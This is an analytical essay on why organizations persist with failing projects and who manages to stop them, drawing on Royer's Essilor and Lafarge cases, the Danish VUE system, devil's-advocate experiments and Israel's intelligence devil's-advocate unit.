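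Experiments that Bénabou cites provide some support for the model's psychological assumption. People who received objective data on how their IQ ranked against others' adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, which suggests that people distort news mainly when it matters to them. But Bénabou acknowledged that no one had yet formally studied such thinking at the level of a whole firm or market.

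The model suits Enron better than Essilor. An Enron employee with a pension in company stock could lose a lot if colleagues kept going. A research manager at Essilor had other duties and a secure employer, and the shareholders bore most of the 300 million francs. For a manager who wanted to save the lens factories, colleagues who pressed on were helping, and in that situation Bénabou's mechanism does not spread denial. The model also leaves out the two Lafarge members who took a champion's word, because they were copying a judgment they couldn't make themselves. Showing them the test results should be enough to change their minds, whereas a person in denial has already seen the results.

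### Believers who arrive as believers

People in a company can also come to share a belief without anyone persuading them. Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* describes two ways this happens. When results depend on making the right decisions, people prefer to work with others who share their assumptions, because they expect those colleagues to decide correctly. People who work together also learn from the same experience, so their beliefs converge. This convergence is often harmless, since a team that has watched a product pass several good tests ought to agree about it.

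The first source, selection in who joins and stays, is more misleading. Suppose that people's estimates of a project's chance of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that only those with estimates above 60% want to join. The average estimate is 50% among people at large but 80% among the staff, even though nobody has changed their mind. Bad news then leads everyone to correctly lower their estimate by 20 points. The staff's estimates now run from 40% to 80%, with an average of 60%. If those who have fallen below 60% leave, the average among the remaining staff is 70%. The staff average has therefore dropped by only 10 points, even though everyone lowered their estimate by 20.

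These numbers are also invented, but the pattern is recognizable. Top management at both French companies picked believers for the projects. By Royer's account, the only early critics joined by accident. Essilor's was the direct boss of the manager whose plant was to make the lens, and Lafarge took on its critic because it had trouble finding anyone with experience of both minerals and projects. The Lafarge critic's resignation would have raised the group's average confidence.

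Van den Steen argues that hiring for agreement reduces the problem of employees pursuing their own aims, but that firms on average invest too much in it from an outsider's point of view. Van den Steen also treats a shared culture as a possible side effect of decisions people make for other reasons. That culture can outlast the people who began it. If a company refills its vacancies from the same pool of volunteers, new staff won't bring new opinions.

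Sorting and contagion call for different remedies. Royer's interviews came too late to tell them apart, but a company could do so fairly easily by asking recruits how likely the project is to succeed, once before they start and again six months later. High estimates before they start would suggest sorting, while a rise over the six months without good news to explain it would suggest contagion.

### Experiments on group identity

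Experiments can show what the same people would have done if they had felt less like members of a team, which cases can't. In *Sticking to our guns*, Haslam, Jetten, Webley and colleagues (2006) ran two experiments in which they led some participants to think of themselves as members of a group and others to think of themselves as individuals. All of them followed an organizational project through three phases of growing difficulty, while the researchers measured their attitudes toward the project and their willingness to fund it. In both experiments, the participants who thought as group members stayed committed through all three phases, while those who thought as individuals lost faith and reduced their funding.

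This is better evidence of cause than Royer's cases, because the experimenters decided who would think in which way. It also allows a comparison that her two failed projects don't, between people with and without a shared attachment who see the same project go wrong. But the people who identified with the group were not necessarily mistaken to continue, and study participants have much less to lose than employees whose careers and savings are at stake.

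*Resolving not to quit* (2018) reports two later experiments, with 63 and 61 participants, in which people did three rounds of a performance task and received negative feedback. Those first asked to think about one or five groups that mattered to them were more likely to keep practicing than participants in a control condition. In the second experiment there was also evidence that their performance improved. Participants belonged to these groups, but no shared project was at stake, so some of the persistence in the 2006 experiments may have come from a general resilience that belonging gives people. That resilience is useful when practice helps but wastes effort otherwise. An experiment could separate resilience from belief by asking participants to estimate the project's chance of success and paying them for accuracy.

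### The dispute over "When Prophecy Fails"

The most famous study of a belief that survived bad news is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue the believers the day before. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on December 21, Martin announced a new message saying God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had barely tried to win converts before now held their beliefs more firmly and sought publicity. The book became a classic illustration of cognitive dissonance, Festinger's theory that people find conflicting ideas uncomfortable and try to reduce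 the conflict.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. He first argues that the group was recruiting long before the prophecy failed. In April 1954 Martin was already receiving messages that told her to spread the news. Her follower Charles Laughead sent out an announcement in August. The book says that apparently none of the more than fifty recipients published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine. Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing" on December 18. The saucers had by then missed a first appointment, so his note could describe people already coping with a disappointment, but that wouldn't explain the April messages or the magazine announcement.

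Kelly's second point is that the researchers interfered with the group and helped to produce the event they reported. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to come, he pressed the members to admit it, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead, who had lost his job over his beliefs, gave a long speech about how much he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and declared that his own doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened up and started to write, and the message about the cancelled flood followed.

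Third, Kelly argues that the belief did not last. The group broke up, Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the twenty-four volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled neither defend nor describe the prophecy. This is the weakest of the three points. Martin's remark could equally be a retreat or the kind of reinterpretation that Festinger expected. She and the Laugheads dropped the failed prediction but kept the wider belief that had led to it, that aliens were sending messages. Kelly also accepts that members kept their beliefs for a few days, and that the book has some evidence of belief into January 1955.

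The evidence from other groups is mixed. Kelly lists several later studies in which failed prophecies did not produce the predicted zeal. In two of them, recruitment by the Jehovah's Witnesses fell after failed predictions. But two influential reviews, by Melton in 1985 and Dawson in 1999, concluded that religious groups often survive such failures. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones. Kelly also reports that, of Melton's five examples of survival, two fell apart at once, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify the fate of a fourth. These are serious objections to any claim about how often groups survive. Still, the Jehovah's Witnesses exist today, so a movement can outlive several failed predictions, even if the failures don't help it grow.

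Since Kelly's work, Martin's group can no longer be cited as proof that disproof strengthens belief. This does little damage to Royer's account, because Essilor never faced a fixed date that would test its belief, as Martin's group did on December 21. Essilor's bad news was disappointing sales and faults that the researchers might still fix, which left room for hope. If anything, the revised story supports Royer's emphasis on clear criteria, since even people who expected a flying saucer gave up the prediction once its date had passed. Kelly's evidence about Riecken also shows how social support can sustain belief. Martin was in despair until Riecken, whom she respected, came back into the room and said that he believed.

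### What is left of Royer's process model

Magnus Mähring and Mark Keil make the most direct criticism of Royer. Mähring and colleagues summarize an earlier version of her model, in which projects escalate when collective belief produces groupthink, a cohesive group of decision-makers and lenient procedures. Projects de-escalate when the belief shatters, newcomers break up the group, and people begin to judge the project on economic criteria. Mähring and colleagues add, citing a 2003 paper by Mähring and Keil, that this model "did not prove stable across the studied cases".

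Royer's own two cases show that the sequence is not fixed. At both companies, the newcomers arrived while people still believed in the project, and they ordered or prompted the economic evaluation. That belief ended only afterward, if at all. The procedures were also lenient in different ways. Essilor went for years without a standard for scratches, while Lafarge wrote down sensible conditions for its plant and then ignored them. Insisting on criteria might have helped at Essilor, but not at Lafarge, which already had them and needed someone able to refuse the money.

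The separate links are better supported than the sequence. A weak test gives weak evidence whatever order events come in, and a believer who overrates the test will grow more confident. Outside research also gives some support for the importance of criteria. In 1999, Keil and Robey surveyed 42 information systems auditors about twelve factors that might help a project turn from escalation to de-escalation, and found support for seven. These included clearer criteria for success and failure, more regular evaluation, publicly stated limits, and separating the people who approve a project from those who evaluate it. Because one would also recommend that separation to counter self-justification, the survey supports Royer's advice more than her claim that belief was the cause.

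She has good evidence that the belief existed, and the experiments on group identity make it plausible that a shared attachment prolongs a failing project. How much it contributed beyond the effects of self-justification, silence and the wish to protect jobs is unknown, because nobody measured these separately while the projects were running. The weakest part of the model is the idea that the belief has to collapse before a project can end. At Lafarge, many team members accepted the task force's figures and still rejected its recommendation, but top management stopped the paper filler project.

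## The exit champion and the other people needed to stop a project

Somebody had to put those figures in front of Lafarge's top management and argue for acting on them. Royer calls this person an exit champion, someone who tests a project's viability, gathers hard evidence and, if the project fails the test, works to have it stopped. Essilor's exit champion was the head of research who took over in 1989, and Lafarge's was its new director of operations. Team members later said that without these two people the projects would probably have gone on for months or even years.

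An exit champion may also find that a project is sound. Royer stresses that neither of her two exit champions began with a decision against the project. They inherited many bad signs but no consistent data. Both had replaced people who left, not been appointed to end the project, and they investigated on their own initiative. People who have ended a project have a reason to say they began with an open mind, but what these two did fits the claim. Essilor's head of research took several months over his assessment, and Lafarge's director set up a task force before recommending anything. Essilor's top management also rejected the advice to stop, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had appointed him to end the project.

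Exit champions have a lot in common with project champions. Both appoint themselves to the role and need the energy to overcome obstacles and disbelief. At other companies Royer studied, the exit champions had been project champions at other times in their careers.

An exit champion needs stronger evidence than a project champion. A project champion works while little is known and can win people over with a hunch. An exit champion has to remove the uncertainty, because believers will take comfort from any remaining doubt. Project champions also often break a company's procedures, while exit champions usually have to restore them or introduce new ones. If the company has no criteria for stopping, the exit champion has to agree on some with the believers, or the two sides will interpret the new data differently.

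Project champions and exit champions both risk their reputations. A project champion will look foolish only if the project eventually fails, which may take years, whereas an exit champion's reputation suffers immediately for questioning something popular, even if the criticism is correct. Persuading the company to stop doesn't repair the damage, because the company then never finds out how the project would have ended.

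The rewards are also unequal. A successful product brings its champion prestige, while people called the exit champions at Essilor and Lafarge villains or destroyers of dreams. The project champions avoided confronting them publicly but questioned their motives. An exit champion at another company told Royer they acted because they disliked spending time on worthless work. Royer suggests that companies should tell stories about people who saved them millions by stopping something, as they do about people who launched a great product.

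### Five conditions for success

Each company also had an early critic who failed to stop the project. Comparing these two critics with the exit champions suggests five conditions for stopping a project: inside knowledge, credibility with leaders, hard evidence judged by agreed criteria, backing from someone with authority, and willingness to accept the personal consequences.

| Condition | Early critic, Essilor | Early critic, Lafarge | Exit champion, Essilor | Exit champion, Lafarge |
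|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge | Yes | Yes, but new to industrial products | Yes | Yes |
| Credibility with leaders | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard evidence and agreed criteria | No | Partly | Yes, after the full review | Mostly |
| Backing from authority | No | No | For a review, then for stopping | For stopping the paper filler |
| Willingness to bear the cost | Stopped asking | Stopped asking, later resigned | Yes | Yes |

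All four people had inside knowledge, so that knowledge can't explain why two of them failed. Royer thinks an exit champion must be directly involved in the project because colleagues can easily dismiss a verdict from elsewhere in the company as ignorance or rivalry. That is plausible, but neither of her two main cases includes an outsider who tried to stop the project and failed.

Credibility separates the two pairs cleanly. Top management thought well of both exit champions, and their contacts in the company supported them when they decided to stop. Essilor's early critic had a reputation for always saying no. Ignoring such a person sounds like prejudice, but there is a sensible reason to discount the objection. In an invented example, a habitual skeptic objects to 90% of the projects that will fail and to 80% of those that will succeed. A more selective colleague objects to 60% of the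 failures and 10% of the successes. A manager who gives a project a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1, should revise the odds after an objection to

habitual skeptic: 1.5 × 0.8/0.9 ≈ 1.33, or 57%;

selective colleague: 1.5 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.25, or 20%.

The skeptic objects to more of the bad projects, but each objection carries little information. This may be why experience as a project champion helps, since it shows that the person sometimes supports projects. Essilor's managers still made a mistake, because they could have investigated whether the lens was viable without trusting the judgment of the man who asked.

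Lafarge's early critic is the most useful of the four cases. This manager could have pointed to a bad test and to the conditions top management had set for the plant, but had no one senior who would insist that those conditions be met. Evidence and criteria are therefore not enough to stop a project without credibility or backing.

Top management at Essilor at first rejected the advice but still ordered a review. So an exit sponsor, the person or body with formal authority who backs an exit champion, doesn't have to agree with the champion at the start. It may be enough for the sponsor to insist on an answer.

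Both exit champions failed at their first attempt and kept trying. They could take that risk because they had other responsibilities and would still have a job when the project ended. A company can therefore meet the last condition either by finding someone brave or by making the role less dangerous.

Four people are too few to show which of the five conditions matter most, particularly since the exit champions also had the advantage of coming later. If Essilor's critic had stopped the lens project around 1979, he might have been wrong.

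### Critics who are not exit champions

A devil's advocate argues against a proposal because someone assigned them to. An exit champion has to find out whether the objections are true, and may end up defending the project. Management sends an executioner to close a project, so the executioner isn't free to defend it. If the executioner's report would have been negative whatever the facts, it gives the team no evidence about the project.

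CBS Executive Education reports in *The most expensive mistake is not the error, but continuing it* that Royer recommends appointing exit champions with the authority to halt projects. This goes beyond her article, in which the exit champions appointed themselves and could only recommend stopping. She also says that top management may be unable to designate one. She instead asks senior executives to recognize the role, make clear that they welcome opposition to popular projects, and demand firm evidence from the opponents as well.

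A messenger brings bad news to people able to act on it. Auditors often do this because their job is to check projects, but few can stop one. For *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) interviewed 42 information systems auditors by telephone about one project each. He distinguishes the "mum effect", people's reluctance to pass on bad news, from the "deaf effect", managers' refusal to listen to it. One auditor said that telling an executive vice president to end a favorite project would probably be "career suicide". Another had lost a job for blowing the whistle. A third wrote many critical reports until the company took the auditor to lunch and said it would not need any more reports.

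But one audit manager told the audit director that a new system could crash the company's core business processes, and they took the case to the board of directors, which cancelled the project. The manager acted as an exit champion by seeking a decision as well as reporting the problem. The manager had thought about quitting, and credited the support of the audit group and executive management. The case suggests that an auditor with a strong sponsor can fill the role, although it is one person's account of a success.

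Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, evidently used the same interviews for their survey of what helps to turn a project around. They compared the period when a project was escalating with the period when it turned around, and found support for seven of twelve factors: clearer criteria, public limits, regular evaluation, separation of approval from evaluation, less tolerance of failure, more awareness of the problems and more attention to outcomes.

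If none of the twelve factors mattered and the usual 5% threshold applied, chance would produce an average of 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 positive results, so seven is far too many to be luck. A shared bias is a more serious worry, because an auditor who knows that a project recovered may remember the later period as better managed in every way. Greater awareness of problems is also almost part of the definition of turning a project around, so finding it tells us little about causes.

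The results best fit the condition about evidence and agreed criteria. Keil and Robey found no factor that always turned a project around. In most cases, people such as senior managers, internal auditors or external consultants started the change. Auditors may notice the contributions of other auditors more than those of a programmer who complained a year earlier. Still, the variety of people is a good reason to doubt that every project needs the same kind of person to turn it around.

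Opposition alone also seems to do little. In 1991, Markham, Green and Basu studied champions of research and development projects and their "antagonists". *Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior* (2000) describes antagonists as people in management, marketing, production or customer service who oppose such a project, generally in a friendly way. They appeared to be reacting to the presence of a champion, and had no apparent effect on a project's resources or on whether it ended. Champions did find resources and protect projects from termination, and they were as likely to support poorly performing projects as good ones.

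If that is right, a board can't tell how well a project is performing from whether it has a champion. The finding on antagonists is less certain, because they may tend to appear where there is a strong champion. They would then be opposing the best protected projects, and any influence they had would be hard to see. The finding still fits the French cases, where the people who only objected changed nothing.

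### The Danish university system

The fullest study of how these people work together concerns VUE, an administration system for all of Denmark's universities. Mähring and colleagues reconstructed its history from more than 800 pages of documents and six interviews. In 1991 the Finance Committee of the Danish parliament granted the project 45 million kroner, about 6 million euros, and expected a working system by 1994. The education minister, Bertel Haarder, was its project champion. When the president of Copenhagen University compared VUE to an oversized bridge, Haarder hammered a chair on the floor until the chandelier clinked, by the president's account. VUE's development manager lost his job after warning that the project had too little money.

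After the minister asked for another 5.1 million euros, the Finance Committee hired the consulting firm McKinsey, which found in 1995 that VUE was in clear danger of failing. That October the auditor general reported that the project was 18 months late and that its estimated cost had nearly tripled to 17.3 million euros. The newspapers were scathing. The government responded by reorganizing the project and continuing it. It made the VUE Center, which ran the development, an independent body under the ministry, took future costs out of the ministry's budget, set a new deadline of August 1998 and allowed universities to leave the project, which had been compulsory.

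Mähring and colleagues explain this by saying that VUE had a strong project champion but no exit sponsor or exit champion. The claim about the project champion is doubtful, because Haarder had left the ministry in January 1993. His successor, Ole Vig Jensen, twice asked for more money for VUE although he hadn't started it, so a newcomer does not necessarily become an exit champion.

By 1998 the three largest universities had refused to adopt the system, which left it covering about half of Denmark's students. The software supplier, WM-data, also announced further delays. In 1999 the auditor general's second report found that VUE's development had cost three times as much as estimated and taken five years longer, that fewer than half of the expected institutions were using it, and that the ministry had hidden facts from the Finance Committee. The total cost had reached 47.7 million euros,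 including more than 19 million euros spent by the institutions.

This time ministers acted, and the government moved VUE to the research ministry, whose minister told the universities to pay for further development. The government then tried to sell the VUE Center but gave up, partly because buyers would have had to serve the universities for only one year. It closed the center early in 2000. The universities kept the parts that worked, with outside companies to maintain them.

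Mähring and colleagues identify seven roles in this process.

| Role | Who filled it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | The auditor general and WM-data | Brought the bad news |
| Exit sponsor | Parliament's Finance Committee | Controlled the money and kept up the pressure |
| Exit champion | The ministers of education and research | Investigated, looked for an alternative and carried it out |
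| Exit catalyst | The large universities, the press and the public | Made the failure harder to ignore |
| Exit blocker | The VUE Center, small universities and colleges | Resisted closure or set conditions for it |
| Legitimizer | A lawyer, Per Harder, and the consultants Jacobsen & Associates | Supplied outside findings that helped to justify the exit |
| Scapegoat | Haarder | Took the blame, which made stopping easier for others |

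The messengers had information but no power over the project, so they needed a sponsor who would listen and could act. The Finance Committee could do this because it controlled the money and oversaw many other projects. It pressed the ministers, who also faced continued pressure from the universities' refusals and the press coverage. The ministers then had to deal with the colleges that already depended on VUE, but reports from outsiders gave the ministers political cover.

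Harder's report served as cover for closing the center. He finished it in April 2000, six months after a news agency announced the closure, so the finished report cannot have informed the decision. The education minister, Margrethe Vestager, used it to argue that the ministries were right to withdraw and that no official had been grossly negligent. This also made stopping safer for the civil servants, since nobody would face dismissal or a lawsuit. Haarder, who was no longer in charge, got much of the blame, though Mähring and colleagues caution that this was not necessarily fair.

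The name "exit blockers" is too negative, because their resistance can preserve something useful. The small universities and colleges said they needed STADS, the part of VUE that handled student records, and their resistance probably helped save it. By 2007 every Danish university except one was using STADS. An exit champion with complete power and no patience for objections might have scrapped it.

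A warning that fails to stop a project can still give someone the means to stop it later, as the warnings of 1995 did. The government responded to them partly by giving institutions permission to leave. Copenhagen University and Copenhagen Business School used that permission in 1998, and their refusal helped to end the project.

The study's main weakness is that it assigns roles by their effects. In 1995 the Finance Committee received bad news, controlled the money and hired consultants to investigate. It looks very much like an exit sponsor, and the chief reason for not calling it one is that the project continued. The claim that projects stop once a sponsor appears is therefore partly true by definition. A better test would define the sponsor beforehand, for example as a body that withholds money until it gets an answer, and then measure how often such bodies end failing projects.

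The six interviews were with a university manager, the VUE Center's managing director and two people at WM-data, so the study relies on documents for what ministers and the committee were thinking. Lars Mathiassen, one of its four authors, had helped write the Jacobsen review, which the study classes as legitimizing. The team cross-checked its sources to limit bias, and the basic chronology is public. A single case can show that a combination of roles is possible without showing that all seven are necessary, and Mähring and colleagues don't claim that they are.

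### Inside or outside the project

VUE's exit champions questioned the project from outside, but Royer says that an exit champion must be directly involved in it. Mähring and colleagues also disagree with her view that exit champions bring about an exit alone, and write that exit champions are not "lone rangers".

The difference over involvement is smaller than it looks. Being dismissed as an outsider is a serious risk for a research manager who has to persuade people, but much less of one for a minister who can withdraw the money. The ministers also got inside knowledge secondhand, from the auditor general and consultants who had examined the project. They answered for VUE to parliament, so they weren't outsiders in the way a rival division is. Like the exit champions at Essilor and Lafarge, they had inherited responsibility for something they hadn't started.

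The "lone ranger" objection is a fair criticism of what Royer emphasizes, but less fair as a criticism of her evidence. Her exit champions relied on supporters at several levels. The exit champion at Lafarge had a task force, and at Essilor reviewers commissioned the market study that top management needed. These supporters did some of what legitimizers do, though Royer doesn't name their role.

The five conditions are therefore better understood as conditions for a group. In another invented example, each of five managers has an even chance of meeting each condition, independently of everything else. A given manager meets all five with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. The chances for the group are then

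at least one manager meets all five alone: 1 − (31/32)⁵ ≈ 15%;

between them they cover all five: (31/32)⁵ ≈ 85%.

The second figure assumes that the managers cooperate, and getting them to do so is the hard part. Somebody who knows the facts must reach somebody whom the leaders trust, and the message must get to the leaders intact. The person who is punished for speaking may also not be the one who gets the backing. *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (Keil and Mähring, 2010) describes how the FBI removed an internal whistleblower who had tried to draw attention to its failing case-file system. In 2004 the FBI hired an outside consultant to review the system, and in March of that year its director told Congress that the bureau had corrected the problems. The consultant reported in January 2005 that the software was essentially unusable, and the FBI cancelled it after spending $170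 million.

Authority alone is not enough to stop a project either. When the chief executive of the London Stock Exchange wanted to scrap Taurus, a system for settling share trades, he had trouble convincing the other decision makers. Keil quotes him recalling that they were "fighting to find some reason to carry on".

At a European bank that Keil and Mähring call EuroBank, the insider who proposed stopping a project was not the decision maker. In the 1990s the projected cost of the bank's new deposit system grew to more than three times the approved budget. Two outside reviews had criticized how the bank was running the project, but experts from the IT department explained the past troubles and argued that every alternative was riskier. The members of the steering committee voted individually, and all of them voted to continue. Some months later the IT director, under pressure from the incoming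 chief executive to hold down costs, proposed scrapping the new system and renovating the old one, which astonished the committee and left it deadlocked.

The director knew the project well, and his proposal carried weight because he headed the department that had been defending it. He took a risk by making it, although the demand for savings gave him some protection. That demand also makes him a less clear example than the exit champions in France, because he had to meet a cost target as well as judge the project.

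The incoming chief executive held a hearing and decided to redirect the project instead of ending it. The bank stopped regular work for a month to reassess everything, cut all the functions it could do without, and changed the staff and management. It ended up with a reliable system that was still running when Keil and Mähring wrote about it. Nobody knows whether renovating the old system would have been cheaper. But the redirected project was different from the one the committee had voted to continue, and without the director's proposal there might have been no hearing. The director forced a decision that he had no power to make himself, so the chief executive could choose a better option than the one he had proposed.

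## Whether a skeptic can be appointed

The exit champions at Essilor and Lafarge appointed themselves, and could do so only because retirements, a reorganization and an illness had opened their posts. A company may wait years for such luck, so the usual advice is to assign someone to object. Macmillan's *Resist Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, recommends devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. Porchlight Books' *Let's Get Persian* offers managers nine ways to introduce disagreement, from informal devil's advocacy to a formal devil's advocate review.

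The argument for assigning the role depends on four claims: too few people volunteer objections, assigned objections improve a group's thinking as much as sincere ones do, an official role protects the critic, and the people in charge will act on what the critic finds. The French cases support the first claim, since each project had one early critic, who soon gave up. But a shortage of volunteers is also a reason to make volunteering safer, as Royer recommends. Appointing someone is better only if the other three claims hold too.

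### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Devil's advocacy does well in experiments that compare it with consensus. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups make strategic decisions by devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The first two methods led to better recommendations and assumptions, though members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to explain the difference. Groups that argued produced significantly better work than their members' average, while consensus groups did not. Arguing apparently helped groups use what their more capable members knew.

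According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. It is unclear which form of organized conflict is better. The 1986 groups produced better assumptions with dialectical inquiry, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the opposite in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, which studied 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Their devil's advocacy groups also took longer.

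These comparisons can't show whether a devil's advocate is as good as a colleague who really disagrees. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two experiments on that question at Berkeley, and describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Each participant favored a low sum, under $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the others were preprogrammed. In some groups everyone seemed to agree, and in others one person seemed to argue for a high sum. That person's arguments were always the same, but some participants were told they were the person's real opinion and others that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

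Afterward the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a better devil's advocate would solve the problem. Groups of four discussed a management issue for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed from a script. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led them to propose more solutions and more creative ones. It made no difference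 on any measure whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real view or whether she believed what she argued.

The last result counts most against appointing a skeptic, because a woman who was known to believe her own arguments lost her effect when the experimenter had asked her to make them. A company that gives its most convinced critic the title of devil's advocate may therefore make the criticism less effective. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat role-players differently because role-players can't be persuaded to change position.

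All the dissent in these experiments was scripted, including the "authentic" kind. The experiments are therefore a clean test of how an audience reacts to a label, but they leave out the main advantage a real dissenter often has, which is knowing something the others don't. The participants also had nothing at stake. Their thinking and their list of solutions improved, but someone who considers both sides of a failing project may still decide to continue it.

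*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result from 201 employees and managers who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option beforehand, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group favored information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly by affecting the group's confidence. Essilor's managers might have commissioned their market study years earlier if they had been less confident.

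Only one of these experiments measured escalation directly. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. Some groups also assigned one member to play devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

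This suggests that the procedure works best when it supports someone who already disagrees. An official turn to speak may stop two people from dismissing a third, while the third person's sincerity makes the objection worth answering. That explanation is a guess. The result also comes from a single experiment, in which groups moved money between options but didn't have to close anything down. Escalating less is not always wiser, and Greitemeyer and his coauthors discuss whether the groups behaved rationally.

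### Paying one person to argue each side

Nemeth's participants received ready-made objections, but in a company someone has to find them. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why it can be better to pay two people to argue opposite sides than to pay one impartial person to investigate both. An employer often can't see how hard an investigator looked, and can only reward them according to the decision that follows.

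In an invented example, a company can stop a project, expand it or carry on as before. A search for strong evidence against the project has a 50% chance of finding it, and so does a search for strong evidence in its favor, whatever the other search finds. Each search takes the searcher one unit of effort. The company acts as follows.

| Evidence found | Decision | Bonus for a single investigator | Bonus for a paid critic | Bonus for a paid supporter |
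|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only against | Stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only in favor | Expand | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Carry on | No | No | No |
| Neither | Carry on | No | No | No |

Suppose a single investigator earns a bonus whenever the company changes course. The chance of a change is then

one search: 0.5;

two searches: 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A second search takes effort without raising the chance of a bonus, because evidence on one side cancels evidence on the other. The investigator will therefore search only one side, however large the bonus. Paying a bonus when the decision is to carry on is worse, since an investigator who does nothing will always earn it. Other combinations of bonuses fail too, because searching both sides pays the average of what the two single searches pay but takes twice the effort, so one of the single searches is always more attractive.

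Now suppose the company pays a critic only if the company stops the project, and a supporter only if the company expands it. If both search, the critic earns the bonus when the critic's search succeeds and the supporter's fails, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A critic who doesn't search can't earn the bonus. Any bonus above 4 therefore covers the search cost of 1, because 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the same is true for the supporter. With bonuses just above 4, the company's expected payment is little more than the two searches' combined cost of 2.

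Essilor's lens project had several unpaid supporters but nobody whose job was to look for evidence against it. Adding a partisan critic to a project like this can make the evidence as a whole less one-sided. Unlike an exit champion, a paid critic can leave the favorable evidence to the project's supporters.

The argument holds only if the judge has not already decided. If the managers are so attached to the project that they act on evidence against it only one time in five, the critic's chance of winning drops from 0.25 to 0.05, and the bonus has to exceed 20. If they would never stop the project, no bonus is large enough, and a sensible critic will just repeat familiar objections and collect a salary. Courts keep the judge separate from the lawyers, but in a company the judge is often an executive who approved the project.

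Advocates also have a reason to hide what hurts their case. A critic who gets a bonus if the project is cancelled won't volunteer a successful test, so the company depends on the supporter to find it. If the company can recognize good evidence and pay for it directly, it may not need two people. One investigator who earned slightly more than 2 for each solid finding, whichever side it helped, would search both sides. Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning is therefore strongest where managers can't judge the quality of the research themselves.

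*Partisan Advocates* extends their model to contracts that pay for information as well as for decisions, and concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. In the example, a critic for whom a decision to stop would be privately worth 3 needs a bonus of only a little over 1. Nemeth and the economists both prefer sincere critics, Nemeth because she thinks people take them more seriously, and the economists because such critics work for less in their model.

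### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel has the best-known permanent devil's advocate. After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack in October 1973, an investigating committee recommended that military intelligence set up a department to challenge its own assessments, which it did in 1974. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turned out to be true." According to an undated commentary in Al Majalla, the unit sees the same intelligence as the research branch whose conclusions it disputes.

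In September 2023 the unit did its job. Its head warned that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation because it saw Israel and Saudi Arabia moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority recovering. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the television station Channel 12, lists four of his warnings. He wrote to senior decision-makers in the army and the government on September 21 and 26. He also made the argument in a speech at an annual assessment session on September 26 and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence on September 27.

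Other agencies disagreed. JNS's *Two weeks before Oct. 7, Mossad said Hamas deterred* reports that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, wrote at about the same time that the Hamas leadership in Gaza was clearly "not interested in a military confrontation". The Times of Israel describes no response to the four warnings, and the army was not ready when Hamas attacked southern Israel on October 7, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251.

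The account of the warnings comes from a letter the officer wrote on December 3, when everyone had reason to want to have been right. But he gave dates and said that the two notes had gone to many people, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. What the recipients should have done is less clear. He predicted a confrontation soon and gave political reasons for it, but a reader could have agreed with him and still expected only rockets. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that a military inquiry later found that the army had grossly underestimated Hamas's capabilities, and a better forecast of Hamas's intentions would not have corrected that mistake.

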